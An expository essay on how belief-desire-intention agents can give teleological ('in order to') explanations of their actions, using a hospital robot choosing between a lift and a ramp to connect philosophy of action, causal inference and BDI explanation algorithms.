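# Teleological explanation and forward models in explainable autonomous agents

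## Agents that have beliefs, goals and plans, and the questions people ask them

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores beliefs about the world and goals, and commits to plans (its intentions) based on both. The design dates from the 1980s. Its early uses, as Rao and Georgeff reported in *BDI Agents* (1995), included air-traffic management at Sydney airport, fault diagnosis on the space shuttle and air-combat modelling.

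Such a program stores its beliefs and goals separately, so it can answer "why did you do that?" much as a person would, by giving the goal of the action and the beliefs that made the action seem a good way to achieve it. An explanation of the form "A in order to G" is *teleological*, while a *mechanistic* explanation, "A because C happened", cites the earlier events or conditions that produced the action. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the goal in a teleological explanation is also a cause. This question matters in practice for machines, because a program can easily print a plausible goal that did not influence its action.

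Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver medicine to a ward by 10:00 and can use either the lift or the ramp. It takes the lift, and a nurse who expected it on the ramp wants to know why.

### Intention as commitment

The philosopher Michael Bratman thought that an intention is more than a desire combined with a belief. On his view, a robot could want the medicine on the ward and believe the lift will get it there without intending to take the lift. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he pointed out that someone can reasonably want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there is no time for both, but that it would be irrational to intend both. People use intentions to coordinate what they do over time, so their intentions have to fit with each other and with what they believe.

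Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) applied the idea to machines in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. They start from the claim that a rational agent "is committed to doing what she plans", and explain how the commitment helps her. Someone who has decided to go to a meeting stops weighing whether to go. She works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and plans the rest of the day on the assumption that she will attend. This reduces how much she has to think, which matters because the world keeps changing while an agent thinks.

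An agent that never reconsiders its commitments will carry out plans that no longer make sense, but one that reconsiders at every step spends its time reconsidering instead of acting. The air-traffic system that Rao and Georgeff describe takes a middle course. It chooses a landing order and keeps to it until all the aircraft have landed, or until it no longer believes that the next one can land at its assigned time. A change in the wind alone does not make it reconsider, though classical decision theory would call for recomputing the whole sequence.

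The beliefs that explain an action are the ones the agent held when it committed to that action, and they may have changed by the time it acts. For example, the robot might decide at the pharmacy door to take the lift, then learn halfway down the corridor that the ramp is unusually quiet. It now believes the ramp is quiet, but that belief played no part in its choice of the lift.

### One turn of the cycle

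The psychological terms "belief", "goal" and "intention" refer to ordinary data in the program. A belief can be a variable or a database entry. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes beliefs as the agent's own view of its surroundings, which may be partial or inaccurate. A goal is typically a description of a state to bring about. An intention is a plan, or a stack of plans and sub-plans, that the program has started but not finished.

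The program runs a loop over these data. Languages differ a good deal in the details, but the basic steps have stayed largely constant through the history of the field, according to de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan in *BDI Agent Architectures*. For the hospital robot, one turn goes roughly like this:

1. It reads its sensors and any messages.
2. It updates its beliefs. (The lift's indicator light is on, so the lift probably works.)
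3. It chooses a goal to pursue, here the delivery.
4. It looks in its plan library for a plan that serves the goal and whose conditions it believes to hold.
5. It carries out the next step of the plan and goes back to the start.

The plan library contains the programmer's knowledge. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) write each plan as a triple (τ, γ, β). The trigger τ is the event that makes the plan relevant, the context condition γ is what the robot must believe before it may use the plan, and the body β lists the steps. One of the hospital robot's plans might have the trigger "new goal: medicine on the ward", the condition "the lift works" and the body "drive to the lift, ride up, drive to the ward". Another might have the same trigger, the condition "the ramp is clear" and a body that uses the ramp instead.

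If the robot believes both conditions hold, it has two usable plans and must pick one. De Silva and colleagues report that in many BDI languages the choice is arbitrary or follows the order in which the plans appear in the program. Such a robot may take the lift because the lift plan comes first in the program. It would have done the same with no deadline, so "in order to arrive on time" would be a bad explanation of its choice even if it did arrive on time.

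The hospital robot is more sophisticated because it weighs its options and holds beliefs with degrees of confidence, whereas most BDI languages store facts that are either present or absent. Neither feature is unusual. De Silva and colleagues list several extensions with graded or probabilistic beliefs. Rao and Georgeff began with decision trees that had probabilities and payoffs, then reduced these to yes-or-no values for cases where nobody has good estimates.

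The loop must also let the agent drop intentions that no longer apply. Jason, a popular BDI platform, supports this, as *Toward Campus Mail Delivery Using BDI* (2020) describes for a task quite close to the hospital robot's. Researchers are still adjusting this part of the design. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) sets out a cycle in which the agent starts each turn by removing goals it believes it has achieved. A change of belief can then trigger a quick reaction inside any plan already under way.

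### What people want to know

People want explanations for only some of what a robot does, and surprise helps predict which. Wang and colleagues gave 33 volunteers from universities short descriptions of a kitchen robot behaving oddly. In one, a user asks the robot to move the cups from the table to the dishwasher. The robot is nearer the table but opens the dishwasher first, because it cannot open the door with its hands full. The volunteers rated their surprise on a five-point scale and said whether they would like an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by about 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). The volunteers were academics reading text beside a still picture, so the exact figure may not carry over to a real ward, but the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt.

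Surprise implies that the person expected something else, so a "why?" question often leaves an alternative unstated. The nurse is really asking why the robot took the lift *and not the ramp*. A good answer is a *contrastive* explanation, which cites only what separates the two. The robot did have medicine to deliver, but saying so doesn't answer the nurse's question, because it would have carried the same medicine on the ramp.

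"Why?" can also mean either "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction that Sakai and Nagai (2021) borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*. In their example, a user asks for a cold fizzy drink and the robot heads for the pantry, where the drinks are warm, instead of the refrigerator. The robot could answer "how come?" with "Your younger brother drank it this morning" and "what for?" with "So that you can have a cold drink when you go out later." These answers could both be true of the same trip. Sakai and Nagai think the second kind of question is particularly important for robots, and it is the one that calls for a teleological explanation.

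People also ask about the outcome of an action the agent could still take ("What if you take the ramp?") or could have taken on a trip that is already over ("What would have happened if you had taken the ramp?").

### Seeing, doing and imagining

To answer "what if you take the ramp?", the robot needs a *forward model*, which predicts what follows from an action in a given situation. A forward model of the environment is called a *world model* and is often written P(next state | state, action). In *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) treat a world model as one of the two main parts of any agent that plans ahead, along with the planner that uses it. Even a BDI agent without an explicit world model has something like one in its plan library, which Bratman and colleagues describe as beliefs about which actions are useful for which effects under which conditions.

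A forward model predicts, but its predictions may rest on mere correlation. The standard tool for keeping causes and correlations apart is the *structural causal model*. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) give in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, it has four parts: the variables of interest, some unobserved background variables, a function for each variable of interest that sets its value from its causes and the background, and a probability distribution over the background. A small one for the robot might read

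Route ← f(Deadline, Belief about the lift)

Arrival ← g(Route, State of the lift, U)

where U stands for everything else that can hold a robot up, such as a corridor full of trolleys.

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the function that normally sets X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. For example, do(Route = ramp) sends the robot up the ramp regardless of what it would have chosen, which tests how taking the ramp affects its arrival. The intervention do(Deadline = none) removes the deadline and shows whether the route changes, which tests the robot's reasons for choosing that route. Conflating these two tests causes much confusion.

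A *counterfactual* is a claim about how a particular case would have gone if something had been different, given what actually happened. For example, if the corridor was full of trolleys this morning, it is still full of them when we imagine that the robot took the ramp.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels along these lines. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) calls them association, intervention and counterfactuals, and pairs them with seeing, doing and imagining. The questions people ask the robot fit into these levels as follows.

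| Question | What an answer needs | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Does the robot usually have a deadline when it takes the lift? | Records of past trips: P(deadline given lift) | Association |
| What if you take the ramp? | The effect of the ramp on arrival: P(on time given do(ramp)) | Intervention |
| What are you taking the lift for? | The goal, and the effect that the robot expects the lift to have on it | Intervention |
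| Why did you take the lift and not the ramp? | What the robot would have chosen this morning with another goal or other beliefs | Counterfactual |
| What would have happened on the ramp? | The outcome this morning by the other route | Counterfactual |

The third row is open to dispute. Pearl lists "Why?" under counterfactuals. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) divides the robot's why-questions between two levels, with "Why am I going to do it?" under intervention and "Why did I do this instead of that?" under counterfactuals. This division seems right as far as it goes. Before the trip, the robot can explain what the lift is for by naming a goal and predicting an effect. After the trip, to say that this goal decided its choice, the robot has to make a claim about what it would have done that morning without the goal.

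The levels matter because questions at different levels can have opposite answers. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented population in which doctors tend to give a drug to patients with high blood pressure. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't, so the drug appears to help. But if everyone were given it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one were. In this population, high blood pressure occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease, so the doctors have been giving the drug mostly to patients it helps, and it harms everyone else. At the counterfactual level, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken the drug. Neither pair of survival rates contains this information, and no experiment could measure it directly, because those patients have already died.

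On a ward, too, a nurse who has watched the robot for months may know that it takes the lift whenever it has a deadline. The deadline may be the cause, or the urgent deliveries may all fall in the morning, when laundry trolleys block the ramp. Her observations fit both explanations, and more months of watching the same routine would not separate them. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that data from one level almost never settle the questions of a higher one.

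As an exception, they note that someone who has the mechanisms themselves can compute an answer at any level by simulating them. The designer of a BDI agent can often do this for the agent's choices by removing a goal and running the program again. Nobody can do this for the lift and the corridor, so the robot has to rely on a model that may be wrong.

### The lift and the ramp

The robot is 90% confident that the lift works. A working lift gets it to the ward on time with probability 0.95, and a broken one never does. The ramp gets it there on time with probability 0.70. If it doesn't matter whether the robot arrives on time, it takes the ramp, which uses less energy.

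A robot has medicine to deliver by 10:00 and takes the lift. It tells the nurse, "I took the lift in order to arrive on time." This raises the questions of what would make the explanation true and what would show that the goal caused the choice. The robot's action and explanation are not enough to show this, because a robot that always runs the first plan in its file could have taken the same lift and said the same thing.

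## Why explanations by belief and goal are called teleological

"I took the lift in order to arrive on time" presents an action as a means to a later state of affairs. Such explanations are called teleological, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. Aristotle listed ends among the possible answers to a "why?" question, alongside the events that set something in motion.

The later state may never come about. If the lift sticks between floors and the medicine reaches the ward at 10:20, it is still true that the robot took the lift in order to arrive on time. A mechanistic explanation, however, requires its cause to have occurred, so "the robot was late because the lift stuck" is false unless the lift stuck.

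Some writers use the label "teleological" more widely than others. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any explanation that refers to a purpose, a function, or an agent's goals, intentions or desires, and gives "intentional", "purposive" and "functional" as other names. The philosopher Scott Sehon uses it for explanations that he considers non-causal. *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge* (Kietzmann, 2022) finds the teleological form in the work of Donald Davidson, the best-known defender of the view that such explanations are causal. The label therefore describes the form of an explanation, and does not settle whether the goal also caused the action.

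### Whose purpose it is

The wide sense of "teleological" covers purposes that don't belong to the agent. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of traffic laws, which exist to coordinate drivers, though no single agent need have that goal. This sense matters for machines because almost every part of a machine has a purpose that someone gave it.

Suppose the hospital robot has a bumper that cuts the motors on contact. We can truthfully say that the robot stops in order to protect patients, but protecting patients is the engineers' purpose. The robot has no goal concerning patients, and it would stop even if that left it in the path of a fast-moving trolley.

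The robot that always runs the first plan in its file is a harder case. Perhaps its programmer put the lift plan first because the lift is usually faster. Punctuality then explains the order of the plans, and indirectly the route, but it was the programmer's reason, not the robot's. The robot does have a goal of its own, since with no delivery to make it would have stayed at the pharmacy. It took the lift in order to deliver the medicine, but it didn't choose the lift over the ramp in order to deliver it on time.

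### No influence from the future

A teleological explanation doesn't require the robot's arrival to have caused its earlier choice of the lift, which would be impossible because causes come before their effects. When the robot chooses at 9:50, it already has a goal (medicine on the ward by 10:00) and a prediction that the lift gives it a chance of 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%, of arriving on time, against 70% for the ramp. The goal and the prediction are *about* ten o'clock, but both are in the robot's memory before it moves, so together they can fully cause the choice.

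In *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, Compagno (2024) draws a stronger conclusion from the direction of time, that an intention is not a cause. Suppose smoking has just two effects, pleasure and lung damage, and smokers know about both but smoke for the pleasure. They would quit if cigarettes stopped giving pleasure, but not if cigarettes merely stopped damaging their lungs. Compagno argues that intentions differ from causes because a cause brings about all its effects, while an intention is directed at only some of them. He thinks adding intentions to a causal model as extra causes would create a loop, because those causes would have to respond to their own effects.

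Agents intend only some of the effects they expect. The robot expects the lift to use more energy than the ramp, but it doesn't take the lift in order to use energy. Its choice involves no causal loop, because its planner responds to a *predicted* arrival, which a forward model computes before the wheels turn, and ranks the routes by the goal stored in memory. The stored goal can therefore be a cause of the choice, even though the arrival itself cannot.

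### Reasons without causes

Much of the modern debate starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She thought that an action is intentional if the question "why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* retells her best-known example. A man is moving his arm up and down to operate a pump. He is operating the pump to pump water, and he is pumping the water, which is poisonous, to poison the people in the house. Each answer to "why?" describes the same movement by a further purpose it serves. If he had answered "I didn't know I was pumping water", he would not have been pumping water intentionally.

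According to Anscombe, the man's understanding of this order of means and ends is part of what makes his movement the action it is. She called this understanding practical knowledge, and held that he has it without observing himself.

The same order appears in the practical syllogism, a form of reasoning that goes back to Aristotle and ends in an action. In Aristotle's example, a man thinks that walks are good after lunch and that he has had lunch, so he takes a walk. Georg Henrik von Wright, a Finnish philosopher, used the syllogism to explain what other people do. One of his examples comes out roughly like this:

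1. She intends to ring the bell.
2. She thinks she has to press the button in order to ring it.
3. So she presses the button.

Reading these lines from the bottom up explains why she pressed the button. Von Wright believed that, with suitable qualifications, the first two lines logically imply the third. He thought a causal explanation needs a law of nature to connect cause and effect, so he concluded that explanations by reasons are not causal.

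The philosopher A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and that a driver's intention to signal is not logically distinct from signalling. Davidson replied, convincingly, that describing an event by its cause does not make the two the same thing. For example, a sunburn is by definition a burn caused by the sun, and the sun still causes it.

### Davidson's challenge

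In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson argued that a reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards actions of some kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. Kietzmann thinks many of Davidson's opponents could accept that much. Davidson also argued that the reason for which someone acts is the cause of the action.

The argument for the second claim depends on cases where a person has a reason to do something and does it, but for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but he went because he wanted a haircut. Davidson holds that the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for cream soda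 did not. Philosophers who reject this need another way to distinguish the reason Larry acted on from the one he only had, a problem now known as Davidson's challenge.

A robot can be in Larry's position. Suppose the hospital robot also has a standing goal of recording the lift's noises for the maintenance team. Taking the lift serves both goals, so a program that prints a goal the action serves could print either one.

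Davidson's argument is an inference to the best explanation, so opponents can answer it with a different explanation that works as well. Kietzmann finds two such explanations. One is Anscombe's account, in which the reason for which someone acts is the one she practically knows to be her reason. This account has trouble with self-deception. For example, Adrian gives money to his friend Betty and sincerely believes he is doing it to help her, when he really wants to look generous.

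Von Wright's later work deals with such cases by appealing to how other people interpret the agent. He holds that the right explanation is the one that best fits the agent's situation, character and past, and that ideally the agent comes to agree with it. There is no further fact that the interpretation has to match. He wrote that "efficacious reasons are precisely those in whose light we understand the action." Kietzmann adds that Davidson's own theory of how we interpret one another is much the same and makes no use of causes. That may be true, but the theory concerns how people find out about reasons, and Davidson's challenge was about what makes one reason the real one.

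### Causes that go astray

Davidson himself found a serious problem with the causal view. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement and would have justified it, if only in the sense that it got him what he wanted, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

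The same thing can happen in a program. Suppose the deadline makes the route planner consider so many more possibilities that it runs out of time. A safety routine then sends the robot along its default route, which happens to be the lift. Without the deadline, the planner would have finished and chosen the ramp. The goal caused the robot to take the lift, which was a good way to achieve the goal. But the robot did not take the lift in order to arrive on time, because no prediction about arriving played any part in sending it there.

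Philosophers have suggested several repairs. Some require the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement. Others require that the desire guide the movement throughout, or that the movement be sensitive to relevant information. The sensitivity condition correctly excludes the climber's case, because his grip would have loosened even if he had learned that a safety latch made letting go useless. It also correctly excludes the robot's case, because the safety routine would have sent it to the lift even if the lift had been the slower route. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers have not agreed on any solution that covers every case.

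Sehon takes this failure as evidence against the causal view. In his 2016 book *Free Will and Action Explanation*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that neither the proposed repairs nor attempts to reduce teleological explanation to causal explanation succeed.

Sehon's own view is easier to see in his earlier book, *Teleological Realism* (2005), which Stoutland sets out and criticises in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*. For Sehon, when Joan goes to the kitchen in order to get a glass of wine, we explain her behaviour by the future state she is directing it towards, without citing an earlier state that caused it. We identify that future state by assuming that she acts in ways appropriate to her goals, given her circumstances and what she knows, and that her goals have some value from her point of view.

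Sehon answers Davidson's challenge with counterfactuals. To find out which of two goals Joan acted for, we ask what she would have done if the action had served one but hindered the other. In a later example from Sehon and a co-author, Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. She would have eaten it even if it had not been delicious, but not if it had been unhealthy, so she ate it for her health. A causal theorist will ask what makes these counterfactuals true, if not the causal influence of Mary's desires. Sehon answers that they rest on the purposive structure of her action, which is basic and has no deeper explanation in physical science.

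Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, calls the dispute a stalemate because the causal theorists have no causal account of what makes a chain deviant and the teleologists have difficulty with counterfactual situations.

Stoutland makes a different objection, that Sehon turns every reason into a goal. Someone may wave back at a friend because the friend waved, without trying to achieve anything. BDI agents can also act for a reason without pursuing a goal. A robot might have a plan that stops it whenever a nurse says "stop", and "because you told me to" would be a good reason to give her. A programmer could restate it as "in order to obey you", but only by inventing a goal that the program doesn't contain. Explanations by reasons and teleological explanations therefore overlap heavily but are not quite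 the same.

### When the goals are entries in a file

If a robot's goals are data, a programmer can delete one and run the robot again. This is roughly equivalent to removing Larry's desire for a haircut and sending him down the street again, which nobody can do. Being able to do this with a robot changes how the rival views compare.

Davidson's view supports the test of removing the deadline and running the program again. If the route changes, the programmer still has to check how the deadline changed it, because the robot with the overloaded planner would also pass this test. She has no general theory of deviance, but she can read the program to see whether it chose the route by comparing predicted arrival times.

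Anscombe's view suggests that the source of the robot's explanation matters. If the explanation comes from the same record of intentions that steers the wheels, it is about as close to practical knowledge as a program of this type gets. The robot is more like Adrian if a separate routine composes the explanation afterwards.

Davidson objected to Anscombe that a man can press hard on a page to make ten legible carbon copies without knowing whether he is succeeding. Kietzmann considers such cases marginal, but a robot with an 86% chance of arriving on time routinely acts without knowing that it will succeed.

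I think von Wright's standard does worst here, as does any standard that stops at the best interpretation. Two robots might have only ever had urgent deliveries, with one comparing arrival times and the other running the first plan in its file. They have the same history and habits, so the best interpretation of one is also the best interpretation of the other. But if the programmer removes the deadline, they take different routes because of a difference that existed before anyone interpreted their behavior.

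Sehon's questions about what the agent would have done lead to almost the same experiments as Davidson's view, but the two disagree about how to interpret the results. In a program, the causal workings of the code clearly make the answers to those questions true. Sehon might accept this, because he denies that a heat-seeking missile is an agent on the grounds that a causal explanation can replace the teleological one without loss. He says the same of wasps, but not of cats. By that test, the hospital robot probably isn't an agent either. So one could agree with Sehon about people and with Davidson about robots, and an engineer can test the effects of a robot's goals without first settling the argument about people.

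### Predicting with goals, and with beliefs

*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) describes the three "stances" that Daniel Dennett thinks a person can take to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, she predicts its behaviour from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, she assumes that it will work as its designer intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, she treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires.

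Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Its opponent could hardly calculate what the circuits will do, but she can assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules. She can then rank the legal moves from best to worst and expect it to play one of the top few.

The intentional stance does not require the machine to have a goal stored in its memory, and Dennett has applied it even to thermostats. This makes it useful for systems whose internal workings nobody can inspect, but it also means that a successful prediction is weak evidence about what produced the behaviour. For example, a nurse who supposes that the first-plan robot wants to be punctual will predict its behaviour correctly until a morning when it has no deadline.

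Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough for people to judge whether an automated decision was justified, if it also tracks the system's behaviour. This condition comes close to the tests above if the explanation must still track behaviour when goals and circumstances change, but the first-plan robot meets it if the tracking only has to hold in usual cases.

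A simpler way to predict what an agent will do uses its goals and leaves out its beliefs. It assumes the agent will do whatever achieves its goal in the world as it actually is. Some researchers call this the *teleological stance*, and it works well as long as the agent's information is correct.

Predicting an action from the agent's goal alone fails when the agent is mistaken. Psychologists show this with a well-known test for children. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves it to a second box. The children are then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. Someone who considers only Sally's goal will say the second box, where the marble is, and young children tend to give this answer. To answer correctly, they have to realise that Sally still believes the marble is in the first box.

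Suppose the lift broke at 9:45 but its indicator light stayed on. Only the ramp now leads to the ward, so the teleological stance predicts that the hospital robot will take the ramp. The robot goes to the lift instead, because no information about the breakdown had reached its sensors. The better rule is that an agent will do what would achieve its goal *if its beliefs were true*. The explanation likewise needs both a goal and a belief. The robot went to the lift in order to arrive on time, and it believed that the lift worked. People usually leave out the belief when it is true and everyone shares it.

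### Reasons and what lies behind them

The indicator light led the robot to believe that the lift worked. The light therefore helps explain why the robot took the lift, but in a different way from the robot's wish to be punctual. The psychologist Bertram Malle, who studies how people explain behaviour, separates an agent's *reasons* from the *causal history* of those reasons. Reasons are the beliefs, desires and likings on which the agent based its choice. The causal history is whatever gave the agent those reasons, such as upbringing, character or a bad night's sleep, and the agent may be unaware of it. "She voted for the new clinic because she wants shorter queues" gives a reason, and "because she comes from a family of doctors" gives causal history. Malle separately treats accidents and other unintentional behaviour, such as stumbling, which people explain by causes rather than reasons.

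The indicator light and the programmer's decision to rank punctuality above saving energy are both part of the causal history of the robot's choice. Changing either could send the robot up the ramp. So if we change something and see whether the robot chooses differently, we will pick out the causal history along with the reasons. To tell them apart, we have to know which factors the robot weighed when it chose.

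### Four kinds of explanation and two kinds of "if"

Gyevnar and colleagues sort explanations of behaviour into four "explanatory modes". They don't call the mechanistic mode "causal", because in everyday speech a cause can be any kind of reason.

| Mode | Pattern | A car that stops | The hospital robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleological | x happened in order to bring about y | It stopped in order to let people cross | It took the lift in order to arrive on time |
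| Mechanistic | x happened because y happened | It stopped because it ran out of petrol | It took the lift because the indicator light was on |
| Counterfactual | If x had been different, y would have happened | If nobody had been crossing, it would have driven on | If it had had no deadline, it would have taken the ramp |
| Descriptive | A restatement of what happened | It stopped because it ground to a halt | It took the lift because it went up that way |

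Strictly speaking, descriptive answers explain nothing, but people often give them. Some authors call the counterfactual mode "contrastive", which is a little confusing because "why the lift and not the ramp?" and "what if there had been no deadline?" are different questions.

When a self-driving car stops because pedestrians are crossing the road, one explanation is "if the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped". This has the form "if not C, then not E", where C is the cause and E is the effect. It correctly identifies what triggered the stop but leaves out its purpose. Another explanation is "if the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians". This changes the car's action and follows the consequences forward, which shows the reason for stopping. Gyevnar and colleagues predicted that people who see a self-driving car as an agent would find the first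 kind of explanation unsatisfying, and their experiment supported this.

The first form does reveal a purpose if the cause it removes is a goal, as in "If I had had no deadline, I would not have taken the lift." Compagno writes the general pattern as "if not want(B) then not do(A)". The second form can be true without giving the agent's reason. If, say, trolleys had blocked the ramp that morning, the first-plan robot would probably have been late by that route, but this had nothing to do with its choice. Similarly, "It would have hit them" explains why the car stopped only if the car stopped because it predicted a collision.

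Gyevnar and colleagues regard teleological explanations as implicitly causal. On their account, the car stopped because it computed that not stopping would have worse consequences. This is close to Davidson's view, with a computed comparison in place of the belief, and it seems right for a machine that actually makes such a comparison.

Goals are useful causes to cite because they are *robust*, meaning that they would still have had the same effect if the circumstances had been different. Someone who intends to drive home will get there even if her usual road is closed, because she will take another. Her turning left at the church is a much more fragile cause of getting home, since a single set of roadworks on that route could stop her from getting there that way.

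Similarly, the hospital robot's deadline is a more robust cause of its reaching the ward than of its taking the lift, because if the robot learns that the lift is out of order, it will go up the ramp to meet the same deadline. A nurse who knows only the robot's goal can guess fairly well where it will be at ten o'clock, but to guess its route, she also needs to know what it believes about the lift.

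## How a belief-desire-intention agent produces an explanation

The hospital robot's goals and beliefs are entries in its memory, so a program can answer the nurse by looking them up. Picking the right ones is the hard part, because by the time she asks, the robot may have finished the delivery and dropped the goal, and its memory holds many beliefs unrelated to the lift. Most methods follow roughly the same steps. They keep a log, find the action in the program's structure of goals and plans, collect the goals and beliefs connected with it, shorten the list and put what remains into words.

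These methods take no account of the robot's 90% confidence in the lift, so suppose for now that it simply believes the lift works.

### Keeping a log

An agent could save a copy of its whole memory at every step, but this would slow it down. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, record only key events, such as a new belief, a change of goal, a choice of plan or an action. From these, a program can work out what the agent believed and wanted at any earlier point. The hospital robot's log might include these entries:

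| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 9:46 | Belief added: the lift works |
| 9:47 | Belief added: the ramp is clear |
| 9:48 | Goal added: medicine on the ward by 10:00 |
| 9:49 | Action: pick up the medicine |
| 9:50 | Conditions found true: "the lift works", "the ramp is clear" |
| 9:50 | Plan selected: take the lift |
| 9:50 | Action: drive to the lift |

A real log is longer and messier, partly because agents switch back and forth between intentions. Koeman and colleagues number the intentions so that the explainer doesn't attribute a step taken for one intention to the plan for another.

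The interpreter, the software that runs the agent's reasoning cycle, does the logging. If a programmer wrote the logging into the agent's plans instead, an interruption between an action and its log entry would leave the log wrong. Someone might also edit a plan later and forget to update the logging.

To explain an action, the program searches backwards through the intention the action belongs to and finds the most recently chosen plan that contained the action. It then finds the condition that made the plan usable and the event that triggered it. The program could continue back to the start of the run, but it stops at the reason for choosing the plan. Users can click on a belief to ask why the robot held it.

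Koeman and colleagues tried this on tutorial programs, including one for a robot that lifts rubble, and on a program that steers an uncrewed aircraft between the legs of an oil rig. The aircraft program's developers thought its users would find the explanations useful, but nobody had yet asked the users.

### From the tree to a list of reasons

A programmer can draw an agent's plans as a *goal-plan tree*, with its main goal at the top and its actions at the bottom. At some goals the agent has to do everything on the branches below, and at others it chooses one branch. Here is a small tree for the hospital robot, with a footbridge added as a third route:

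- Medicine on the ward by 10:00 (do all, in order)
  - Pick up the medicine
  - Reach the ward (choose one)
    - Take the lift, *if the lift works* (do all, in order)
      - Drive to the lift
      - Ride up
    - Take the ramp, *if the ramp is clear* (do all, in order)
      - Drive to the ramp
      - Drive up
    - Take the footbridge, *if it is open* (do all, in order)
      - Drive to the footbridge
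      - Drive across
  - Hand over the medicine

This morning the lift works, the ramp is clear and the footbridge is closed. The robot picks up the medicine and drives to the lift.

An early method by Maaike Harbers and colleagues combines a tree of this kind with a log of all the agent's beliefs, goals and actions. When someone asks about an action, an algorithm selects beliefs and goals from the log. Sado and colleagues describe a use for this in training, where trainees can discover that they misjudged an agent by seeing what it actually believed.

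Winikoff (2026) notes in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* that Harbers and colleagues used fixed patterns to select reasons. One pattern might select the goal directly above the action, and another the belief that made the action possible. For "drive to the lift", these would give "to take the lift" and "because the lift works". The nurse could have guessed the first, and the second would also be true of a robot with no deadline.

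Winikoff's own algorithm is more general. It builds on a method that Winikoff and three colleagues published in 2021, which draws on research into how people explain their own choices. People cite what they wanted and what they believed, and they also cite *valuings*, which are preferences for one option over another. The algorithm collects all three:

1. **Desires.** It takes every goal above the action, but leaves out goals where the agent had to choose one branch. "Reach the ward" tells the nurse less than "take the lift", so it drops out.
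2. **Beliefs that made the action possible.** These are the conditions on the branches leading down to the action, along with the preconditions of the action and of everything the agent did before it. The algorithm skips a precondition if an earlier action was bound to bring it about. The robot must be carrying the medicine before it sets off, for example, but it has just picked the medicine up.
3. **Beliefs that ruled out other options.** At each choice, the algorithm adds the failed condition of any branch the agent could not use.
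4. **Valuings.** For any branch the agent could have used but didn't, the algorithm adds that the agent preferred the branch it took.

If picking up the medicine requires the pharmacy to have it ready, the agent gives six reasons when asked "why did you drive to the lift?" The last column of this table shows which of these reasons remain if the nurse asks "why the lift *and not the ramp*?"

| Reason | Where it comes from | Kept for "and not the ramp"? |
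|---|---|---|
| I wanted the medicine on the ward by 10:00 | Goal above the action | No |
| I wanted to take the lift | Goal above the action | Yes |
| The medicine was ready | Precondition of an earlier action | No |
| The lift works | Condition on the chosen branch | Yes |
| The footbridge is closed | Failed condition of another branch | Yes |
| I preferred the lift to the ramp | Usable branch not taken | Yes |

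The algorithm infers the robot's preference from its choice. If the ramp was clear and the robot took the lift, the algorithm concludes that the robot valued the lift more. This conclusion is right for a robot that compares arrival times, but if the robot always runs the first plan in its file, "I preferred the lift" only restates that it took the lift.

Winikoff allows for this with a separate kind of choice, in which the agent tries the branches in a fixed order. The algorithm then adds no valuings and lists only the failed conditions of earlier branches. If the lift comes first, the first-plan robot can tell the nurse only that it wanted to take the lift and that the lift works. Both are true, but the explanation leaves out that the ramp was also clear and that the robot took the lift because of the order of its plans.

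### Answering "and not the ramp?"

Winikoff treats a contrastive question as a filter on the full explanation. Let X be the action and F the *foil*, the alternative the person had in mind. The algorithm drops any goal or condition that lies above both X and F in the tree, because it can't explain why the agent did one and not the other. For goals, this amounts to a set difference:

goals kept = goals above X − goals above F

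The algorithm makes an exception for the point where the paths to X and F diverge, which is "reach the ward" in the case of the lift and the ramp. The agent made the relevant choice there, so the algorithm keeps the preferences and failed conditions for that point. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, because Winikoff reasons that someone who asks about X probably had no trouble with what came before it.

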